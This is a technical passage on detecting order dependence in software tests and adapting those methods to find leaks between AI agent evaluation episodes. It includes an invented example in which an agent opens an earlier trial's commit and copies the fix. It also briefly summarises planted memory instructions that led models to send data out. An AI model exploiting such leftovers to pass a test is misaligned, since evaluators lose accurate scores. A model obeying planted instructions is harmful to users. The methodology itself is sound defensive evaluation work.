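The terms "polluter" and "state-setter" still work for agents if they are defined by probabilities. A polluter lowers the later task's chance of success, and a state-setter raises it. A detector has to estimate the success rate under each history and report the uncertainty of each estimate. With too few runs, a real but small effect will end up in the table's last row.

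### What an agent reads and how it interprets it

A unit test follows fixed instructions, so it usually reads from the same places each time. Of the 96 dependent tests that Zhang and colleagues studied, 59 affected each other through variables that stay in memory between tests, 10 through a database and 4 through files. The researchers couldn't determine the cause of the other 23. A tool that monitors shared variables can detect a large share of these dependencies.

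An agent chooses what to read, so it may go straight to the faulty code in one trial and search the git history in the next. It may also deliberately look for what earlier episodes left behind, especially after its own attempts have failed. Data dependencies are still a useful idea, but a dependency between two particular episodes may be absent when the same tasks run again. A detector therefore has to record reads in every run. It also has to list what the agent could have reached, because an agent that ignored an old solution in one run may use it in the next.

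The effect of text left over from an earlier episode also depends on how the agent interprets it. A unit test typically breaks because a value is wrong or missing. An agent may follow a leftover note such as "use the backup database", which could help it with one task and cause it to fail another.

Small pieces of text can change what a model does. In one case in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, a tool returned "Task complete", and the model stopped before carrying out a planted instruction to send data out. The result looked exactly like a safe refusal. In another case, removing a tool from the list changed a model's actions even though the model had never called that tool. Both examples involve the wording and choice of tools, but text left over from an earlier episode also reaches the model as part of its input.

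Comparing files before and after an episode shows what changed, as it does for unit tests, but not whether the change affects later episodes. To find out, an evaluator can replace what the episode left behind with neutral text of similar length and compare the later episodes' success rates.

### Outside services and overlapping episodes

Programmers often replace an outside service with a mock, a stand-in that returns prepared answers. Mocks can cause order dependence too. Hashemi and colleagues found 55 order-dependent tests and traced 42 of them to mock settings shared between tests and the other 13 to shared files. Still, a programmer who finds that a mock is the cause can reset it.

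The comparison with unit tests holds for simulated services but largely fails for live ones, where an evaluator may be unable to recreate the intended starting state after the first episode. For example, an evaluator can't unsend an email that someone has read, or erase a public website's record of suspicious logins. Without the intended starting state, the evaluator can't measure the right side of the equation directly. An evaluator who has to use a live service can give each episode its own account, and can alternate runs with and without a particular history over the same period, so that changes in the service affect both groups. Episodes with separate accounts can still affect each other if the service limits all requests from one network address.

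Episodes that overlap in time have no simple order. Zhang and colleagues define a test suite as a sequence, but test software can also run tests in parallel. Jest, the JavaScript testing tool in the study by Hashemi and colleagues, runs separate test files in parallel by default but runs the tests within each file in sequence. Programmers can usually turn off parallel execution when they look for dependencies, but agent evaluators often don't have time to run episodes one after another.

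Two episodes that run one after the other have two possible orders. If they overlap and each takes 50 actions, those actions can interleave in about 10²⁹ ways. Most of the differences between interleavings won't matter, but an evaluator can't try every interleaving, and shuffling the start times will cover only a few.

The definition still works if the history includes everything that other episodes do until the harness finishes grading t. The same episode can now be both polluter and victim, since two agents that overwrite each other's files can both fail. A detector needs the time of each action as well as the start time of each episode. It should also compare episodes run alone with episodes run alongside others, which doesn't require reconstructing a single order.

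### Cost and changes of model

Software researchers can often repeat tests thousands of times. Lam and colleagues ran each test suite 4,000 times, and then each flaky test another 4,000 times on its own, using 2,148 hours of processor time in total. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) estimates that it takes at least 170 runs to be 95% sure that a test isn't flaky for reasons other than order.

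That number doesn't transfer to agents, because it depends on how often the flaky Python tests in the study failed, but it gives a sense of how long repeated attempts could take. In Kassis's bioinformatics runs, each attempt could last 35 minutes, so 170 attempts at one problem could take 99 hours. For a ResearchGym task with a 12-hour limit, they could take 85 days. Some agent evaluations are faster. Bounite and Iklassov needed 0.5 to 2.4 hours of GPU time for a run of 400 short cases.

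Lam and colleagues advise developers looking for flaky tests to run many orders a few times each rather than a few orders many times. The advice makes sense for agents as a first search, since a leak may appear only after one particular episode. But confirming a suspected leak requires repetition. By the same formula as before, distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 60% one takes about 390 runs per history. Evaluators of long tasks therefore can't rely on random shuffling. They can use logs to choose suspicious pairs of episodes, or build a history that should have a large effect if the channel works at all, such as a repository that already contains a solution.

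Switching to a new model also adds to the work of detecting order dependence. Dependencies between unit tests generally persist until someone changes the tests, the program or the way they run. In an agent evaluation, replacing the model changes what episodes write and what later episodes do with it, even if the tasks and harness stay the same.

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* raises the possibility that a planted rule that one model stores in shared memory and ignores could still influence another model that reads it. Four OpenAI models each sent data out in 9 or 10 of 10 runs when tested alone. The study hasn't shown such a transfer, however, because the researchers tested pairs of models, one writing and one reading, only before they fixed a problem with the memory tool.

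A list of open channels between episodes is still useful when the model changes, because a shared folder is shared whichever model uses it. But a measured effect, or the lack of one, may not hold for the new model. A more capable model might find and use a solution that its predecessor overlooked, so the evaluator has to measure the effect again for each model.

Leaks can also distort a comparison between models that use the same environment in turn. In the five-trial example, suppose a second model of equal ability runs its five trials after the first has finished. It will almost certainly find a solution already in the environment, and its expected average is 89.5%, against 74.5% for the first model. This expected lead of 15 points comes entirely from going second. To detect this, the harness has to record which model left each change, and the evaluator has to also run the comparison in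 the opposite order.

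## Reordering experiments on software tests

Unit tests run quickly, and most give the same result each time if the starting state and the order stay the same. Programmers can therefore search for order dependence by running a test suite in its usual order, then running it again from a clean start in another order and looking for results that changed. Zhang and colleagues collected 96 dependent tests from bug trackers and found that running the tests in their usual order would not have revealed any of the dependences.

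Choosing which orders to try is hard because even ten tests have about 3.6 million possible orders, and a suite of 392 tests has about 10⁸⁴⁸. Zhang and colleagues proved that deciding whether a test is order-dependent is NP-complete. No known method solves every case quickly as the number of tests grows, but a programmer can easily check whether a proposed order makes a test fail by running it.

Detecting dependencies between tests is hard in general because a result could depend on any combination of earlier tests, but real dependencies are usually simpler. At least 79 of the 96 dependent tests needed no more than two tests to reproduce the dependency, and only two were known to need three. Of the 96, 49 come from a single bug report about Eclipse, a programming tool, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. But later research on Java tests found the same pattern.

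### Reversals, shuffles and short sequences

Zhang and colleagues built a tool called DTDetector to compare several ways of choosing test orders. It starts a new Java process for each order and deletes temporary files afterward, so running one order can't affect the next.

Reversing the test suite takes only one extra run and can expose many dependencies, because every test that used to run before another now runs after it. It can miss a victim if a cleaner runs between the polluter and the victim. Random shuffling takes many runs, but it tries many different combinations of tests before each test.

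A tester can also run each test alone in a new process. This exposes brittle tests but misses any victim whose polluter normally runs later, because the victim passes both alone and in the usual order.

DTDetector can also run every sequence of tests up to a chosen length. With a length of two, it runs each ordered pair of tests in its own process. If a result changes, the tester knows which other test to examine, whereas after a shuffle any of the earlier tests could be responsible.

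Zhang and colleagues tried these methods on the human-written tests of four Java programs, 4,176 tests in total.

| Method | Dependent tests found | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the usual order | 21 | 26 seconds |
| 10 shuffles | 21 | 2.4 minutes |
| 100 shuffles | 24 | 22 minutes |
| 1,000 shuffles | 29 | 3.8 hours |
| Each test alone | 23 | 26 minutes |
| Every ordered pair | At least 24 | Unfinished after a day on one program |

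The 1,000 shuffles found every dependent test the other methods found, plus four more in Joda-Time, a date and time library. Those four change their results only when three tests run in a particular order, so running pairs could not have revealed them. A set of 100 shuffles found only one of Joda-Time's six dependent tests.

Joda-Time was also the only program on which the pair search didn't finish. It has 3,875 tests and therefore about 15 million ordered pairs, which would have taken an estimated 58 days to run. On the other three programs, the pair search found the same dependent tests as the shuffles.

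Zhang and colleagues examined each reported test by hand to rule out other causes, such as the timing of parallel threads. Of the 29 dependent tests, 27 were previously unknown, and the programs' developers confirmed that they didn't want these dependencies.

### The chance that a shuffle reveals a dependency

*iDFlakies* (Lam, Oei and colleagues, 2019) presented a tool that runs Java test suites many times in random orders and classifies the tests that fail. The tool labels a test order-dependent if it passes in the original order but fails consistently in another. It puts tests that both pass and fail in the same order in a separate group. In the resulting dataset, 50.5% of the flaky tests were order-dependent.

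Shuffling finds some of these tests much more easily than others. Wei, Yi and colleagues, in *Probabilistic and Systematic Coverage of Consecutive Test-Method Pairs*, worked out the chance that a victim fails in a random order. Suppose the victim has p polluters and c cleaners, any cleaner can undo the damage from any polluter, and the tests can run in any order. Only the last polluter or cleaner to run before the victim then matters. It is equally likely to be any of these p + c tests, or none of them if the victim runs first. The victim fails if it is a polluter, so

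chance of failure = p / (p + c + 1).

A victim with one polluter and no cleaners fails in half of all orders. If the suite also contains nine cleaners, the victim fails in only one order in 11.

Wei and colleagues describe a victim in a suite of 392 tests for Hadoop, a system for processing large datasets. The victim starts an application and then stops it, which makes the application try to stop every job on a shared list. If a polluter has left a job there that was already stopped, trying to stop it again causes an error. The suite contains two polluters, but 11 other tests clear the list, and another 20 clean up after one polluter but not the other. The victim fails in just 4.5% of random orders.

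Across 249 order-dependent Java tests, the average failure rate was about 38%. Ten shuffles would expose a test with that rate more than 99% of the time. The lowest rate was 1.2%. A test with that rate has an 89% chance of passing all ten shuffles and a 30% chance of passing all 100 if 100 are run. A 95% chance of seeing it fail would require about 250 shuffles.

If a test passes in 100 random orders, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 3% of orders. But even a very large number of passes in random orders doesn't prove that the test passes in every order.

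Without adding runs, testers are more likely to expose a failure if they follow each order in which every test passed with its reverse, instead of a new random order. If a victim passed because its only polluter ran later, the reversed order runs the polluter before the victim. Under the same assumptions as before, the chance that the reversed order fails is p / (p + c), which is always higher than for a new shuffle. In simulated orders of the 249 tests, reversing passing orders raised the average failure rate from 38.0% to 45.3%, and Wei and colleagues made it the default in iDFlakies.

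### Python and JavaScript

Order dependence is also common among flaky Python tests. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* attributes 59% of the 7,571 flaky tests in its dataset to this cause. Like the Java figure, this is a share of the flaky tests found, not of all tests. The percentage also depends on the search method, because shuffling a suite reveals dependencies that repeating the usual order would miss.

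Hashemi and colleagues searched 81 JavaScript projects with 6,398 tests and found the 55 order-dependent tests described earlier, or 0.9% of the total. They shuffled individual tests within a file, groups of tests within a file, and whole files, trying up to ten orders at each level. Of the 55 tests, 52 depended on the order of individual tests and three on the order of groups. The researchers found none that depended on the order of files, perhaps because Jest, the testing tool, runs separate files in separate processes.

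One project contained 35 of the 55 tests. Those 35 tests check how many times the program has called a certain function, and the count carries over from one test to the next. A project's total can therefore reflect one habit that its programmers repeated many times.

Ten shuffles would miss a test like the Hadoop victim about 63% of the time, so the true number may be higher. Hashemi and colleagues report that adding more orders and reruns didn't change their results, which makes a large undercount less likely.

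Some failures that appeared after shuffling had causes other than shared state. The researchers' tool wrote the reordered tests into new files, which broke a test in one project that relied on its original file name. In another project, tests failed because the computer ran short of resources. The researchers had to read the code and error messages before they could call a test order-dependent.

### Covering every pair

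A more systematic approach makes sure that every test runs directly after every other test at least once. With n tests there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs. One complete order contains n − 1 places where one test directly follows another, so covering all the pairs takes at least n orders. For four tests, that means 12 pairs and four orders:

| Order of the tests | Pairs it covers |
|---|---|
| A, D, B, C | A then D, D then B, B then C |
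| B, A, C, D | B then A, A then C, C then D |
| C, B, D, A | C then B, B then D, D then A |
| D, C, A, B | D then C, C then A, A then B |

Mathematicians call this arrangement a Tuscan square. Wei and colleagues explain that one exists for every number of tests except three and five, which need one extra order.

Running the 12 pairs separately would take 12 new processes and 24 test runs, while the square takes four processes and 16 test runs. The saving grows quickly with the size of the suite. For Joda-Time, 3,875 complete orders would replace 15 million separate pairs and, at the speed of Zhang and colleagues' shuffles, would take about six hours instead of 58 days.

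Each polluter runs directly before its victim in one of these orders, so no cleaner can come between them. Each test also runs first in one of the orders, which exposes brittle tests.

Java programmers group tests into classes, and the usual testing software finishes one class before it starts another. Running tests in an order that mixes classes may produce failures that could never happen in practice. Wei and colleagues wrote an algorithm that keeps each class together and still covers every pair. For 121 sets of Java tests, it needed on average 3.7% as many orders and 52% as many test runs as running each pair separately.

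Running some of the orders that the algorithm produced revealed 44 order-dependent tests that earlier studies of the same dataset had missed. One of those studies had run most of the suites in 100 shuffled orders and a reversed order.

Li, Khosravi and colleagues (2023) proposed a less complete version that covers every pair of classes and every pair of tests within a class, but not every pair of tests from different classes. *Reduction of Test Re-runs by Prioritizing Potential Order Dependent Flaky Tests* reports that this version detected 97.2% of the order-dependent tests in their study, using about 105 orders on average.

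Covering every pair guarantees detection only if one other test is enough to change the result. Suppose, in the four-test example, D fails if both A and B have run before it, and C cleans up after them. In the first and third orders, only one of A and B runs before D. In the second, both do, but C cleans up before D runs. In the fourth, D runs first. All four orders therefore pass, although D would fail if the tests ran in the order A, B, D. If C didn't clean up, the second order would happen to expose the problem.

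A clean result also applies only to the tests in the suite. Zhang and colleagues point out that someone could always write a new test that depends on an existing one, so they count only the dependencies that existing tests can reveal. Adding a test may turn an old test that passed in every order into a victim.

### Finding the responsible test

When a shuffle makes a test fail, any of hundreds of earlier tests may be the cause. The tester can narrow them down by repeatedly halving the list. Suppose a victim fails after tests 1 to 8, and test 6 is the polluter. The victim passes after tests 1 to 4 but fails after tests 5 to 8, so the polluter is in the second group. It then fails after tests 5 and 6, passes after test 5 alone, and fails after test 6 alone. Each run has to start from a clean state. With 391 earlier tests, the tester has to halve the list nine times.

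The tester must keep the remaining tests in their original order. If no cleaner ran between the polluter and the victim in the failing order, removing tests can't put one there, so the half that contains the polluter should still make the victim fail. If neither half makes the victim fail, the failure may require a test from each, and the tester can try removing smaller groups instead. Programmers call this extended method delta debugging.

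*iFixFlakies* (Shi, Lam and colleagues, 2019) automated the search. The tool first runs the test alone ten times. If the test always passes, the tool treats it as a victim and looks for a polluter in an order where the test failed. If the test always fails, the tool treats it as brittle and looks for a state-setter in an order where the test passed. A mixture of passes and failures means something other than order affects the result. The search found a single responsible test in 98% of cases and, in a few, two that had to run together.

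Halving can miss polluters that didn't run before the victim in that particular order. Wei and colleagues therefore ran each of the other tests directly before the victim. To find cleaners, they then ran a known polluter, then a possible cleaner, then the victim. If the victim passed, the middle test was a cleaner. For the Hadoop victim, this approach would take 391 pairs, plus 390 three-test sequences for each of the two polluters.

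If a victim consistently passes alone, fails after one particular test (the polluter) and passes again when a cleaner runs between them, something the polluter left behind almost certainly causes the failure. The results don't show what it left. Wei and colleagues had to read the Hadoop tests to learn why the two polluters had different cleaners. The polluters had left different kinds of job on the list.

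A cleaner also helps with repairs, because it already contains code that restores the right state. iFixFlakies copies that code into a patch, and it produced patches for 58 of 110 order-dependent tests. This approach doesn't work when a suite has no cleaner. *A Generic Approach to Fix Test Flakiness in Real-World Projects* gives an example from the Elasticjob project, where one test stores database settings in a shared variable and another checks that no such settings exist. No test in the suite cleared the variable, so iFixFlakies couldn't repair the failure. A newer tool that uses a language model repaired it by adding one line to the end of the polluter.

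### Running a test twice

The methods above run each test at most once per process, so they can't reveal a test that affects its own result when it runs again. The n(n − 1) pairs leave out the n pairs in which a test follows itself. A tester can check these by running each test twice in a row without cleaning up in between. This adds only n short runs, and a changed result points to the test responsible.

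A test can affect its own result when it is run again. In the JavaScript project with 35 dependent tests, one test calls a function and checks that the program has called it exactly once. If a tester ran this test twice, the count would probably be two the second time and the test would fail, making it both the polluter and the victim. The opposite can also happen. If a test's first run fails but creates a file that the test needs, its second run may pass.

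This is the closest match in software testing to repeated trials of one agent task, but there is little evidence about how often unit tests affect themselves. Zhang and colleagues' count of one in 96 may reflect how programmers run tests more than how the tests behave, because programmers who rarely run a test twice in the same process have little chance to notice and report the problem. The count is not evidence that repeated agent trials are safe.

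A test that passes twice may still affect other tests, so running tests twice can supplement reordering but not replace it.

### Leaving out tests that are unlikely to matter

Even an efficient set of orders wastes effort on tests that share nothing with the others. *Reduction of Test Re-runs by Prioritizing Potential Order Dependent Flaky Tests* describes a way to leave out many of these tests. A program reads the code of each test class without running it and lists the static fields that each test uses. A static field is a variable that belongs to the whole class, so its value can survive from one test to the next. The program keeps only the tests that share a static field with another test, then arranges them into orders that cover every pair of them within a class.

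The researchers tried this on 27 sets of Java tests containing 13,909 tests, of which 189 were known to be order-dependent. The program removed 66% of the tests. Using the average number of tests per class, they estimate that this would reduce the number of test runs by 72%, from about 99,000 to 28,000. A class with twice as many tests needs about four times as many test runs, so using the average underestimates the total when class sizes vary.

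The share of tests the program removed also varied widely. In one set, almost every test used a shared field, and the program removed only 1% of the tests. In another, it removed 95%, but the removed tests included two of the six order-dependent ones.

The program kept 177 of the 189 order-dependent tests, or 93.7%. It removed the other 12 beforehand, so they would go undetected however many orders a tester ran. The paper reports 96.6% because it averages the percentages for the 27 sets, which gives a set with one dependent test as much weight as a set with 37.

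The researchers attributed these misses to tests changing state indirectly, through the program they are testing. That state doesn't appear in the test's own code, so reading the test class alone can't reveal the connection. Tools such as PolDet, ElectricTest and PRADET look for such connections by monitoring tests as they run.

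## Tracking what each episode writes and reads

Reordering tests reveals a dependency only when a new order changes a result, so it tends to miss some. Tools that monitor tests as they run can find connections between tests even when no result changes, often in one pass through the suite, by recording what each test leaves behind or what later tests read. These tools tend to report too many dependencies because the record alone doesn't show whether a connection affects a result.

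### Comparing state before and after a test

*Reliable Testing* (Gyori, Shi and colleagues, 2015) presents PolDet, a tool that looks for polluters among Java tests without needing a victim. It captures the shared state before and after each test and reports the test if the two captures differ.

PolDet could have caught a faulty test in Hadoop before any other test could fail because of it. The test changed a shared variable, the path of a test folder, and didn't change it back. When programmers added it, no other test read the variable, so no reordering could have exposed the problem. They later added a test that expected the original path. Under Java 6 the newer test happened to run first, but Java 7 stopped keeping tests in their written order, and the newer test then failed whenever it ran second.

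For variables, PolDet follows every static field to all the objects it leads to and compares their structure and values before and after the test. If something differs, the tool gives the path from the static field to the changed value. For files, it computes a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that changes when the content does, and reports any file that the test created, deleted or changed. Rewriting a file with the same content doesn't count, because the hash stays the same.

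PolDet reported 324 of the 6,105 tests in 26 projects for changing variables. Gyori and colleagues inspected the reports and judged 194 of them relevant, meaning that someone could write a reasonable test whose result depended on whether it ran before or after the reported one. They were not the projects' developers, so some of these judgments may be wrong.

Many of the other 130 reports involved values that a program calculates and stores when a test first needs them. The stored value is a real change, but a later test would get the same answer without it. The researchers set the tool to ignore a few known sources of false alarms, such as the internal counters of a mocking library. Without those exclusions, it reported 575 tests, with many more false alarms.

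The reports traced back to only 46 static fields. For 43 of these, each field's reports were either all relevant or all irrelevant, so a reviewer could often judge a whole group by looking at one field.

PolDet can also miss changes. Java loads some classes only when a test first needs them, so their variables don't exist in the "before" capture. Loading the classes in advance produced 144 more reports, but only nine were relevant. The tool doesn't check databases or network services.

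Only eight tests changed the file system, each by leaving a new temporary file. These files were mostly harmless, although enough of them could fill a disk. Agents probably leave far more behind than these tests did, since their task is often to edit files.

### Matching each read to the last write

Comparing states shows what a test changed, but not which later tests read it. *Efficient Dependency Detection for Safe Java Test Acceleration* (Bell, Kaiser and colleagues, 2015) presents ElectricTest, which records both. It runs the suite once and counts a test as dependent on an earlier one if it reads a value last written by that earlier test.

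After each test, ElectricTest goes through the objects still in memory and tags the new ones with that test's number. When a later test reads a tagged object, the tag shows which test wrote it, and the tool saves the line of code that read it. The tool tracks files and network connections more crudely, counting any two tests that use the same file or network address as dependent, whatever they read or write there.

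ElectricTest made the test suites of ten large Java projects run about 20 times slower on average. Bell and colleagues estimate that running every ordered pair of tests would have taken 2,276 times as long as a normal run. ElectricTest took 35 minutes on Joda-Time, the date library on which the pair search had never finished. Running all the pairs on the same machine would have taken an estimated 77 days.

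ElectricTest achieves this saving but also reports many harmless dependencies. DTDetector reports only dependencies that change a test's result, and Bell and colleagues count 25 that it found in the four programs Zhang and colleagues had studied. ElectricTest found all 25 but also identified 380 tests that read something an earlier test had written. In the ten large projects, an average of 2,609 out of 4,069 tests did so.

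Bell and colleagues describe a function that formats the current time and caches the text for one second. A second test that calls the function within that second reads the text stored by the first, but it would have produced the same text itself. Other dependencies are deliberate. The tests for a MongoDB database driver share one connection because opening a new one each time would be slow.

### Checking the edges by running tests

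*Practical Test Dependency Detection* (Gambi, Bell and Zeller, 2018) describes PRADET, which builds a dependency graph with a point for each test and an arrow for each dependency, then checks which of those dependencies matter. It found 27 dependencies that nobody had reported before.

*Parallelization in System-Level Testing* (Polverino, Di Lauro and colleagues, 2025) explains the checking step with three tests. Suppose the graph has edges from test 1 to test 2, from test 1 to test 3 and from test 2 to test 3, but only the two edges from test 1 matter. To check an edge, PRADET runs the later test without the earlier one but keeps the later test's other dependencies in place.

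Test 2 fails when it runs alone, so PRADET keeps its edge from test 1. Test 3 passes when it runs after test 1 without test 2, so PRADET removes the edge between tests 2 and 3. Finally, test 3 fails when it runs alone, so its edge from test 1 also stays.

Polverino and colleagues wanted to use PRADET on whole web applications, whose shared state is spread across the browser, the application and a database. They judged that tracing the data there was "most likely not feasible" because it would require control over every component. Their version instead starts by assuming that each test depends on every earlier test.

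They also propose a faster method that leaves out one test and runs the rest in their usual order. If everything passes, no later test needed the missing one, so a single run rules out many possible dependencies. This works well for finding state-setters, but it can miss a polluter that normally runs after its victim, because it never runs the polluter before the victim.

### What to record in an agent's sandbox

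An agent's sandbox has the same mix of files, databases and services as a web application, but the evaluator often controls more of it. The harness can usually record every file operation inside a container, though it may be able to record only the requests sent to an outside service.

PolDet, ElectricTest and PRADET all work on Java tests. In the agent studies, Wu and colleagues sent markers through particular channels and Kassis searched command logs, but neither describes a tool that builds a graph of reads and writes between episodes. The recording scheme and algorithm below are therefore a proposed adaptation of the Java tools' methods, and those tools' error rates and slowdowns may not carry over.

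| Layer | Record of writes | Record of reads |
|---|---|---|
| File system | Hashes of all files before and after the episode | None |
| Operating system | Files that each process creates, changes, renames or deletes | Files that each process opens, or looks for and doesn't find |
| Database | Rows added, changed or deleted, with version numbers | Queries and the identifiers of the rows returned |
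| Network | Requests that may change something on a service | Addresses contacted and hashes of the responses |
| Memory store | New entries, the episode that wrote them and the entries they draw on | Entries that the software adds to the model's input |

Comparing file hashes is the simplest place to start, but it has to cover every location the agent can write to. By default, PolDet checks only the working and temporary folders. In the bioinformatics runs by Kassis, that would have missed packages installed elsewhere and changes on shared cloud volumes. Git needs a separate check because an agent can switch back to the original branch, which restores the visible files but leaves the agent's commit in git's internal storage.

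The harness can detect which files an agent read, which hashes can't show, by recording system calls. These are the requests that programs make to the operating system, such as to open, read or delete a file. A system-call trace includes files opened by a script, which a search of the agent's commands could miss. But it doesn't show whether the model saw the content, because a search program may open 10,000 files and print only two lines. The harness therefore also needs to save the text that each tool returned to the model.

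A database's ordinary query log may record the agent's query but not the rows it returned. The harness also has to record searches that return nothing. If an earlier episode deleted a customer, a later search for that customer returns no row to trace back to that episode. The harness can still connect the two episodes if it records the deletion as a write and the search as a read.

The harness should record which process made each change, as well as when. A server that episode 1 started may still be writing files during episode 2, and comparing the files before and after episode 2 would attribute those changes to episode 2's agent. The trace should also cover the grader, which can read leftover data or overwrite another attempt's files after the agent has stopped. Keeping the log outside the sandbox prevents agents from reading or editing it, so one episode can't affect another through the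 log.

### From the log to a graph

With these records, the algorithm is short:

1. Give every episode a number, and give every file, row or memory entry in the verified starting state version 0.
2. Whenever an episode changes or deletes one of these objects, increase its version number and log the episode and the time.
3. Whenever an episode reads an object, or looks for one that is missing, find the latest version at that moment and the episode that wrote it.
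4. If a different episode wrote that version, draw an edge from the writer to the reader, labelled with the object and its version.
5. Discard the edge if the evaluator declared that version as an input to the reader's task.

In an invented example, four coding episodes run one after another in the same container. Episodes 1 and 4 are two trials of the same task, and the evaluator has declared the original project files as inputs.

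| Time | Episode and task | Event | Latest writer | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:10 | 1: fix the login bug | Writes commit 7f3, version 1 | | |
| 9:12 | 1: fix the login bug | Writes build.log, version 1 | | |
| 9:40 | 2: speed up the search page | Reads build.log, version 1 | Episode 1 | 1 → 2 |
| 10:15 | 3: correct the help page | Reads help.html, version 0 | Starting state | Discarded |
| 10:20 | 3: correct the help page | Writes build.log, version 2 | | |
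| 10:50 | 4: fix the login bug again | Reads commit 7f3, version 1 | Episode 1 | 1 → 4 |

The resulting graph has two edges:

```
Episode 1 -- build.log, version 1 --> Episode 2
Episode 1 -- commit 7f3, version 1 --> Episode 4
Episode 3    (no edges)
```

The edge to episode 2 is harmless. The agent searched every folder for the word "search", and the program printed one line from the old build log, a routine message about a file the agent had already opened. The edge to episode 4 matters because the agent listed all the branches, opened the commit from the first trial and copied the repair. Even if the agent could have fixed the bug without help, the evaluator can't count this pass as a second independent success.

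Four episodes form six pairs of an earlier and a later episode. Using the log, the evaluator can narrow these to two, then resolve one of them by reading the saved text. For 100 episodes there are 4,950 pairs, so a log can save a lot of work before the evaluator starts repeated runs to measure an effect.

The graph describes only the order in which the episodes ran. If episode 3 had run before episode 2, the agent in episode 2 would have read version 2 of the build log, and the edge would have come from episode 3. ElectricTest also records this relation between a reader and a later writer. Bell and colleagues call it an anti-dependency, because the later writer must not run between the original writer and its reader.

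The fifth step has to discard particular versions of a file, not the whole file. Suppose episode 3 had edited help.html and a second trial of that task had then read the edited page. The file is a declared input, but its new content came from an earlier agent, so the edge should stay. Similarly, ElectricTest lets a test read the default value of a variable on its ignore list without creating a dependency, but reading a value that another test wrote does create one.

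Matching a read to only the latest writer can also miss an earlier one. If episode 3 adds a line to the end of build.log, the file still contains what episode 1 wrote, so an agent that reads it depends on both episodes. The harness can either track which episode wrote each line or, more simply, draw an edge from every episode that has added to the file since the last full overwrite.

Leaked material can also pass through several episodes. If episode 2 had copied the login repair into its notes and a fifth episode had read them, the direct edge to episode 5 would come from episode 2. The evaluator would have to follow the graph back to episode 1 to find the solution's source.

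### Labels for memory entries

Agents with long-term memory often rewrite what they store, for example by summarizing several old notes as one or turning a successful attempt into a reusable skill. The new entry has its own date and text, and nothing connects it to the earlier episodes.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep state between sessions, defines the provenance of a stored item as the source, timestamp and transformation that produced it. For evaluations, the source would include the episode number. If the software merges notes from episodes 1 and 3 during episode 5, the new note should list all three episode numbers.

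The record should include the transformation because rewriting can change a claim's meaning as well as its wording. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Mao and colleagues in which a user made a claim in one session and the agent was tested in a new one. The claim was sometimes worded more confidently in the stored notes than in the user's original statement. Editing those notes made the agents rely on the claim less.

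Labels on derived entries also help an evaluator remove a leak. Lin and colleagues summarize an experiment by Shang and colleagues in which agents built new skills from old ones over several rounds. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing every skill derived from them recovered more, but not all of it. An evaluator who deletes only the note from episode 1 may likewise leave its effects in a summary written during episode 5.

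Existing memory software may not provide the necessary labels. In a small pilot, Ding and colleagues illustrated governance information that current memory wrappers don't expose. An evaluator may therefore have to add the episode numbers in the harness when the agent saves or retrieves an entry.

The cautious rule is to label each new entry with every episode whose material was in the model's input when the model wrote it. But the labels accumulate, so after 50 episodes a general note about checking one's work might list all 50, even if it came from only one. A label that long shows that any of the episodes could have influenced the note, but does little to identify which one did.

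### Planted markers

A planted marker can show with much less work whether one particular route is open. The evaluator generates a random string, puts it in one episode and searches for it in the next. Each test needs a new string, because a reused one could be left over from an earlier test. Wu and colleagues used such markers in their container probes.

An evaluator could start with a scripted episode that needs no language model. The script writes a different marker to each of four locations, namely a temporary file, a git commit, a database row and a memory entry. The harness then runs its usual cleanup and starts the next episode. If the marker from the git commit turns up in that episode, the evaluator knows that git history survived the cleanup. If all four locations had shared one marker, the evaluator could not tell which of them it came from.

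If the harness searches the new sandbox and finds the marker, an agent could have reached it. Finding the marker in the text returned to an agent during an ordinary episode shows that the agent encountered it. Neither result shows that leftovers change scores, because a random string doesn't help the agent with its task.

A missing marker may mean that the test didn't work, for example because the script failed to save the file or the search looked in the wrong folder. The evaluator should first check that the planting episode can read its own marker, then skip the cleanup once and confirm that the search finds the marker. For a channel with delayed writes, the harness should search again at the end of the second episode, since the marker may arrive after the first search.

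Even a sound negative result covers only the channel and conditions tested. A marker's disappearance from the temporary folder gives no information about the package cache, and a test on a local machine doesn't cover a cloud provider that reuses containers. If the provider reuses a container for a random 5% of new episodes, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 marker tests will run in a reused container. About 60 tests would give a 95% chance that at least one does.

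Exact searches also miss text that has changed form. A program might compress or encode the marked file, or summarize it and leave out the marker because it looks meaningless.

### Too many edges

Agents often begin by exploring, and one broad command can connect an episode to every earlier one. If 200 earlier episodes each left a log in a shared folder, a single recursive search that opens every file creates 200 edges. Most of these edges will be harmless, but one of the logs could contain a solution.

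The evaluator can start with the edges whose text reached the model, especially if an earlier trial of the same task wrote that text. Deleting the other edges would be a mistake, because an earlier episode may have installed a library that the agent's build loads without printing anything about it, and the test results may depend on that library.

PolDet's results suggest grouping the edges by location before reviewing them. If 150 edges go through the same package cache, the evaluator can examine that cache once and decide how to treat the group. Some groups will still be mixed, as three of the 46 static fields were, and a location that is harmless for most tasks may hold the answer to one. For example, a cached package shouldn't matter when an agent edits a help page, but it could matter a lot when the task is to install that package.

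### Missing edges

A trace can also miss dependencies, because ElectricTest and similar tools detect only what happens in the run they observe. Comparing the state before and after each episode partly makes up for this, since it lists a commit left by an earlier episode even if no agent has opened it.

A log of reads also misses changes in speed and exhausted resources. The harness can record response times and the remaining memory, disk space and request allowance at the start and end of every episode. A full disk would then at least show up as a difference in starting conditions, even if the later episode never read a file the earlier one wrote.

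Recording can also change an episode's timing. PolDet usually slowed tests by a factor of about 4.5, but by over 600 for two projects. A similar tracer could push an agent past its time limit. The evaluator should therefore use the same tracing in all the episodes being compared, and check some scores with tracing switched off.

Outside services can connect episodes in ways the harness can't observe. Bell and colleagues assume that if two tests contact different servers, those servers don't exchange information. Agents can easily break this assumption. One agent might publish a page on a code-hosting site, and another might find a copy through a search engine. The network log would contain two unrelated addresses, and only the content of the responses could reveal the connection.

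A text log may not fully record even the model's own input. Some systems save the internal state that a model computes while reading a passage, so that it doesn't have to process the passage again. Lin and colleagues report a finding by Zhu and colleagues that reusing this state can lead to a different decision than recomputing it with the same visible text, because the saved state carries information from its original context. The harness would also have to label each saved state with the episode that produced it.

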